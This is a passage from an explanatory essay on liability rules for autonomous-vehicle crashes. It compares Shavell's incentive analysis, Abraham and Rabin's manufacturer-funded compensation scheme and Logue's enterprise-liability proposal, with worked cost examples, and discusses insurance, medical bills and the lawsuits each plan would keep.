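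Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argues in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) that strict liability paid to victims would not make autonomous-vehicle crashes any rarer. He lists Abraham and Rabin's article and Logue's longer 2019 article among those that miss this problem.

In his model, all cars are driverless and every crash involves two of them. Each car's owner loses $25,000, so a crash costs society $50,000. If nobody is liable, each owner bears only their own loss, so the incentive for buyers to want a safer car, and for makers to supply one, is half as strong as it should be.

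Now suppose each maker must compensate the people in its own car. The maker pays $25,000 per crash and passes the expected cost on to its customers, who no longer bear their own losses. A safer car still saves the maker and its customer only $25,000 per crash avoided. In Shavell's example, spending $1,000 more on one car prevents an average of 0.025 crashes. The spending is worthwhile for society because it saves $1,250 (0.025 × $50,000), but the maker and its customer don't spend the money because they would save only $625. The result is the same if each maker pays for the people in the other car.

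Shavell's solution is for each maker to pay the government for the harm to the other car, while the people in both cars bear their own losses. Each side then faces $25,000 of its own loss and a $25,000 payment, the full cost of the crash, so the two sides together bear $100,000 for $50,000 of harm. Shavell explains that this doesn't lead to too much safety, because strangers choose their cars separately and each needs to take the whole $50,000 into account.

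Shavell's claim that ordinary strict liability achieves nothing assumes that buyers know how safe each car is and that they bear their own losses when nobody is liable. Logue rejects both assumptions. If health insurers pay for the injuries and charge the same premium whatever car the customer owns, as Hanson and Logue argued, buyers bear almost none of the loss. In that case, making carmakers pay victims is a large improvement, and Shavell's rule works only half as well as he expects. The table gives the cost per crash that a carmaker and its customer would take into account.

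| Rule | People bear their own losses | Insurers pay, at unchanged premiums |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | $25,000 | $0 |
| Maker pays its own occupants (MER) | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Maker pays people in the other car | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Maker pays the government for the other car's losses (Shavell) | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Maker pays its own occupants, and the government for the other car's losses | $50,000 | $50,000 |

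Shavell's analysis covers only the middle column. None of these authors proposes the combined rule in the last row, which gives the right incentive in both columns because the maker pays for the whole crash whether or not insurance protects its customers. On Logue's view of insurance, MER is better than no liability but charges each maker only half the cost of a two-car crash. Logue's rule could charge much less. If each maker paid only its own occupants' economic losses, it would pay for less than a sixth of the harm (a third of a half).

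The problem is limited to crashes between cars from different makers. When an automated car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, nearly all the harm falls on one side, and the maker pays for it up to the plan's limits. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability can work tolerably well when one side causes the harm and the other suffers it, provided that careless victims cannot recover. That condition favours MER's exclusion of careless pedestrians over a rule with no such defence. If the fund also covered people in conventional cars, an automated car's maker would pay for the injuries on both sides of a crash with a conventional car. MER's incentives would then be strongest in its early years and would weaken as crashes between two automated cars became more common. They would weaken less for a maker with a large market share, because many of its cars' collisions would be with each other.

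Abraham and Rabin, like Logue, expect the price of the car to include the maker's liability costs, but once people have bought a car, a higher price gives them no reason to travel less. In Shavell's example, another 1,000 miles a year causes an average of 0.015 crashes and costs the maker $375. If the maker collects the $375 in advance, the owner will make the extra trips even if they are worth only $100 to him. Shavell expects makers to charge by the mile instead, which a robotaxi company could do through its fares.

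Payments to the government would also ease the conflict over pain and suffering. A maker could pay for the full harm, and nobody would have to buy insurance against pain. But victims would receive nothing from the other car's maker. Shavell replies that people can insure themselves more cheaply than the courts can compensate them. That is often true for medical bills, but Abraham and Rabin point out that Americans are underinsured against long-term disability. Under Shavell's rule, the maker in the cyclist's case would pay the government, and the cyclist would have to find another source for $1.4 million in lost wages.

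## What would remain of lawsuits and car insurance?

In exchange for MER's payments, people hurt by highly automated vehicles would lose almost every right to sue over their injuries. The fund would be their exclusive remedy, even when the crash had nothing to do with the driving software. Abraham and Rabin's examples, all of which victims can sue over today, are brakes that fail, an ignition fault that makes the car accelerate, fuel injectors that start a fire, and a body that protects its occupants badly in a crash.

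The exchange helps people who could never have proved a defect, but it is worse for someone whose brakes were plainly faulty. That person can already win without proving carelessness, and would lose anything a jury might have awarded above the fund's caps. Abraham and Rabin still expect the scheme to survive a constitutional challenge. In 1917 the US Supreme Court upheld New York's workers' compensation law, reasoning that workers could no longer recover as much as before but would receive moderate compensation for every injury.

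### Why failed brakes would go to the fund

The most practical of Abraham and Rabin's four arguments for the exclusive remedy concerns crashes with more than one cause. Suppose a car's brakes fail and its software doesn't find another way to stop safely. If victims could sue over the brakes but not over the software, those who hoped for a large award would blame the brakes, and those who wanted quick payment would blame the software. Manufacturers would argue for whichever cause would cost them less. With one remedy for both causes, nobody has to decide which one to blame.

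They also expect ordinary defects to injure fewer people. An automated car should handle a burst tyre or a dead headlight better than most drivers do, and a weak door matters less in a car that rarely crashes. So victims would give up few good lawsuits, but that alone doesn't justify barring the lawsuits.

MER would also remove most of the threat of defect suits, which is a major reason for carmakers to build safe cars. Abraham and Rabin think the fund's charges could be a stronger incentive, because makers would pay for injuries whether or not the car was defective. They apply the same reasoning to the "trolley problem", for example whether a car should hit a pole and hurt its passengers or swerve into pedestrians. Makers would choose and pay for the results, and regulators could step in if the choices were unacceptable. However, the benefit caps distort this incentive, because the fund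 would pay up to $1 million for a death but would pay medical bills almost without limit. A maker that looked only at its charges could prefer a crash that killed someone to one that left the same person needing several million dollars of care.

Abraham and Rabin's remaining argument is that charging one company is cheaper. Component makers would not pay into the fund, and victims could not sue them for compensation. Law professor David Vladeck had proposed making component makers jointly liable with the carmaker, partly because it can be hard to tell whose part failed. Abraham and Rabin reply that carmakers can negotiate with suppliers in advance. A carmaker that expects a supplier's sensors to cost it $50 a car in charges can demand a lower price or a promise of reimbursement. The two firms then negotiate once instead of after every crash. The savings could be large, since legal fees took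 45 cents of every dollar spent on car-injury suits in a 1987 RAND study that Abraham and Rabin cite.

This immunity requires the law to define who the manufacturer is. Abraham and Rabin picture a carmaker that designs its driving system or buys one from a supplier. Waymo does the reverse, buying cars from other companies and installing its own system. If the law treated the company that built the car as the manufacturer, Waymo would count as a component maker and be immune. In practice Waymo already takes responsibility. According to Changing Lanes, it acts as the legal operator wherever it runs, including in Austin and Atlanta, where Uber handles the fleet's logistics.

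Logue also relies on contracts. He writes in his Cato Institute article that the law could also make other firms in the design, production and sales chain liable, and that their contracts would determine who finally paid. He thinks courts should enforce those contracts unless they leave the cost with a firm that cannot pay it. That condition matters more in his plan than in MER because he proposes no central fund. If a carmaker went bankrupt, people injured by its older cars might have nobody to claim from, whereas MER's fund could still pay them from charges on other carmakers.

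### The lawsuits that would survive

Abraham and Rabin would still let victims sue a carmaker or component maker for punitive damages, which punish egregious conduct, if state law allowed it. They keep this right for cases in which the fund's charges have clearly failed to deter wrongdoing. Their examples of recent misconduct include Takata's defective airbags and General Motors' faulty ignition switches.

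This exception could be larger than it looks. Punitive damages made up $200 million of the $243 million verdict against Tesla. If a similar case involved a Level 4 car after the fund had opened, the family could still seek punitive damages. Alleging egregious conduct would also be the only way to bring a carmaker before a jury, so lawyers would have good reason to try it after any terrible crash. They would then need to show what the engineers knew about the software, in the kind of trial that MER is meant to avoid.

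Victims could sue hackers, vandals, or a road authority whose digital signals failed. But governments often have legal immunity, which Abraham and Rabin note might prevent both the victim and the fund from recovering money. Finally, the fund would not pay if the owner had modified the car in a way that caused the crash, and Abraham and Rabin don't say that the modification must have been careless. The victim would then need an ordinary legal claim against the owner.

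Most car-crash suits do not involve automated vehicles, and MER would not affect them. On the earlier assumptions about a fleet that is one quarter automated, 56 percent of two-car crashes would still involve only conventional cars (0.75 × 0.75). Claims over Level 3 cars would also stay in the courts, so MER would not reduce carmakers' liability risk from those cars. That risk has already led some carmakers to retreat from Level 3, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *Self Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations*.

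Logue would abolish far more than Abraham and Rabin would, including negligence claims against drivers. A pedestrian hit by a drunk driver would claim compensation from the maker of the driver's car. Logue doesn't discuss whether the pedestrian could still seek punitive damages from the driver, or whether a carmaker could recover its payment from a hacker or a road authority.

Logue sees one benefit for drivers in ending defect suits. Carmakers now have reason to add a warning if it would help them in court, even if it confuses or annoys people. If they had to pay for every crash, they would have reason to use only warnings that prevent crashes. That would be useful in partly automated cars, whose drivers need to know when the system can't handle a situation.

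### How MER's fund would work

A small federal agency would run the fund. At first it would charge each maker according to its annual market share. Once it had enough data, it would switch to experience rating, basing charges on how often each maker's cars led to payments and how large the payments were. Abraham and Rabin also suggest showing buyers a model's safety record and its past charges per vehicle, alongside its fuel economy.

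The market-share phase weakens Abraham and Rabin's argument that the charges would replace the incentive from defect suits. Suppose a maker with 10 percent of the market improves its cars and prevents $10 million of claims. The fund's total costs fall by $10 million, but the maker saves only $1 million and its competitors save the rest. Victims could no longer sue the maker for compensation. Abraham and Rabin also don't trust NHTSA's regulators to make up for the lost incentive. They cite a 2015 audit that found the agency's staff poorly trained in statistical analysis and without clear priorities.

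Congress could probably shorten or skip this phase. The fund would open only when about 70 million automated vehicles were on the road, and by then insurers and regulators would have years of crash data for each large maker. New makers with few cars would still need a different starting charge.

Owners of automated cars would still buy car insurance. It would cover theft, damage to the car, and the few liabilities owners would still have, such as those for poor maintenance or careless manual driving. Abraham and Rabin would use these insurers to handle claims on the fund. An injured pedestrian would get the name of the owner's insurer, as drivers do after a crash now, and send it the claim. The insurer would forward the documents, the fund would decide what to pay, and the insurer would pass on the money and collect a commission. The federal government already sells most flood insurance this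 way, with private insurers processing claims that the government pays.

The arrangement suits a family car better than a robotaxi. Abraham and Rabin assume that most passengers other than the owner will be members of the owner's family and so will effectively know the insurer. A robotaxi's passengers are strangers to its owner, and the owner may be the company the fund will charge for the crash. The fund could let those passengers claim from it directly.

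If the fund refused a claim or paid only part of it, an administrative judge in the claimant's state would decide the dispute afresh, usually from documents alone. A federal court could overturn the decision only if it was arbitrary or contrary to law. Abraham and Rabin acknowledge that such hearings have become adversarial in some other no-fault programmes, but expect MER to need few judgement calls. They may be too hopeful, because the judges would have to decide, with large payments at stake, whether an owner was negligent in skipping an update and whether a pedestrian was so careless that the injury did not arise out of the car's operation.

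### Car insurers under Logue's rule

Logue wants car insurers to do much more than forward claims, because they know more about individual drivers than anyone else. Many use telematics, meaning data sent from the car, to track braking, acceleration, speed and cornering. They can offer discounts for gentle driving or fewer late-night trips, and charge by the mile. But Logue argues that they don't make full use of these tools because they pay for only part of the damage.

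Suppose, for example, that a driver stops texting at the wheel, which cuts the expected cost of his crashes by $300 a year. If his car insurer pays seven twelfths of his crash costs, as in the earlier example of a human-driven car, it saves $175 a year and can't profitably offer him a larger discount. If it paid all of them, it could offer up to $300.

Logue's rule would put the whole cost, or at least the economic part, on the carmaker, which can't easily watch how people drive. He therefore expects makers to pay insurers to take over much of the risk, or to require buyers to carry suitable cover. Insurers would set premiums based on each person's driving and compete for careful customers. People might still buy the car and the policy separately, or buy them as a package from a maker and an insurer.

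The maker would need a way to deal with a buyer who stopped paying premiums or became too dangerous to insure. Leasing would help because it could let the maker take the car back. Makers might also prefer to sell to commercial fleets, which are easier to hold to an insurance contract and more likely to be able to pay. Logue presents these changes only as possibilities. He assumes that a driver who lost cover would lose the right to drive, but leaves open how to enforce this.

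Some of these changes are happening without Logue's rule. The insurer Lemonade now rewards miles driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which a human must supervise, because it finds "far fewer accidents", according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Developing News*. Waymo runs its own fleet. Axios' *Assigning blame when robots drive* (2025) reported that insurers are also considering policies that separate the driver's liability from the vehicle's. These developments show that insurers can price automated and human driving differently, as Logue's plan requires, and that competition can bring some of the change he wants under existing law. The benefit of his rule is therefore only any further change it would bring.

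Medical bills are a problem for both plans. Logue says that health insurers prevent wasteful treatment better than car insurers do, and that care paid for through car insurance almost certainly costs much more. Yet his rule would move crash victims' medical costs towards carmakers and car insurers, and he doesn't explain how to keep the health insurers' advantage.

MER would face the same problem, because the fund would pay before health insurance, disability insurance, sick leave or workers' compensation. Abraham and Rabin cite research by law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that requiring auto no-fault insurance to pay medical bills first was a main reason it cost more than expected. They accept the risk because carmakers would otherwise avoid much of the cost of injuries, and they rely on copayments to discourage waste.

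Their rule leaves room for a better answer. A hospital will often bill the patient's health insurer straight away, and the fund would then reimburse that insurer. If the fund repaid only what the insurer had spent, carmakers would benefit from the lower prices that health insurers negotiate. But an insurer that knew it would get all its money back would have less reason to question unnecessary treatment, so the fund might repay slightly less.

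### Would people pay twice for insurance?

Some scholars want businesses to pay for harm without proof of fault, because nobody can see how an AI system reaches its decisions. Geistfeld objects that people would then pay twice for the same cover. He accepts that such a rule could reduce risk, but warns that the extra cost of insurance could outweigh the gain. His view may influence the courts, because he is the reporter, or chief drafter, of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

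Suppose a car's crashes cause an average of $400 a year in medical costs, which its owner's household pays through health premiums. The law then makes the carmaker pay those costs, and handling the claims costs another $80. If health insurers get their money back, collecting it costs them $20.

| Who pays the medical bills | In health premiums | In the cost of the car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurer | $400 | $0 | $400 |
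| Carmaker, and health premiums stay the same | $400 | $480 | $880 |
| Carmaker, and health premiums fall after reimbursement | $20 | $480 | $500 |

To leave the household no worse off, the rule must produce $480 of safety benefits a year if premiums stay the same, but only $100 if they fall by the amount reimbursed. MER's reimbursement rule is therefore a strong reply to Geistfeld if insurers pass the money on. Abraham and Rabin think reimbursement would be easier under MER than after lawsuits. Most suits end in a compromise, which leaves the victim and the health insurer arguing over a sum that doesn't cover everyone's losses. The MER fund would pay medical bills and lost wages in full up to its limits, so in most cases there would be enough for both the victim and the insurer. Logue's 2019 article contains no reimbursement rule, although his 1990 article with Hanson relied on one.

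The table overstates the extra cost for ordinary cars. Drivers already pay for liability insurance, which often covers injuries that a health insurer would otherwise pay for. Logue's rule would replace those payments and add new ones. The extra cost would come from crashes in which nobody is legally at fault, drivers who injure themselves, and victims whose losses exceed the driver's coverage. Geistfeld's objection is also weaker for long-term lost wages, because few Americans have enough disability insurance for the rule to duplicate.

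Logue's deterrence argument is a more serious objection to Geistfeld. Health insurance is a cheap way to pay for injuries partly because insurers don't study which car each customer drives, but for the same reason, their premiums do nothing to discourage dangerous cars. If the carmaker pays instead, average health premiums can fall for everyone while more dangerous cars become more expensive. Geistfeld has to count this benefit in his comparison, but Logue has not shown that it would exceed the cost of administering a second system.

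### Where Logue and Abraham stood in 2026

Congress had passed no liability law for self-driving cars by May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig, and NHTSA left questions of fault to the courts and the states. Logue and Abraham both returned to the subject that year in articles about AI in general.

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue moves closer to MER. He sketches a federal law modelled on workers' compensation, with administrative hearings in place of trials. Scheduled payments would include noneconomic loss, and the law would override state injury suits for the harms it covered. Unlike MER, the plan would make the businesses that deploy an AI system bear the costs along with its manufacturers. He doesn't extend the plan to AI that gives financial advice. A market crash can hurt all of an adviser's clients at once, so the adviser can't insure against it as a carmaker can insure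 against separate car crashes.

The abstract describes a scheme for injuries from AI systems, including autonomous vehicles, and mentions neither human-driven cars nor Abraham and Rabin. Logue's reasoning could still apply to ordinary cars, since his test is not specific to AI. But a law limited to AI would lose one of the main advantages of his 2019 plan. If a driver crashed a car with driver assistance, someone would have to decide whether the injury arose from the use of the AI. The 2019 plan avoided that question by covering every new car, and MER avoids it by excluding vehicles below Level 4.

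Abraham's recent work seems at first to conflict with his and Rabin's proposal. In *Untangling AI Liability* (February 2026), he and Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argue that courts can resolve many AI cases, including early ones about self-driving cars, with existing law or small changes to it. They say a court often doesn't need to know how the software reached its decision, because it can judge the company's conduct or the product's design by an objective standard.

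That is compatible with MER's interim period, when Abraham and Rabin would also leave these cases to the courts. Abraham and Sharkey add that different uses of AI will need different rules, and their options include "legislatively-created approaches", which leaves room for a fund like MER. The emphasis has still changed since 2019, when Abraham and Rabin predicted that software which keeps learning would put "overwhelming stress" on the usual way of judging a design. If courts handle such cases well in the decades before the threshold, the argument for replacing lawsuits will depend more on the cost of trials and the incentives of carmakers.

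Abraham is also optimistic about insurance. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he and Sharkey point out that many existing liability policies already cover harm from AI without mentioning it. They expect insurers to develop specific AI cover too, as they did for cyberattacks. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. If Abraham and Sharkey are right, carmakers should be able to buy insurance under either plan. Geistfeld's objection would remain, because it concerns the cost of insurance, not its availability.
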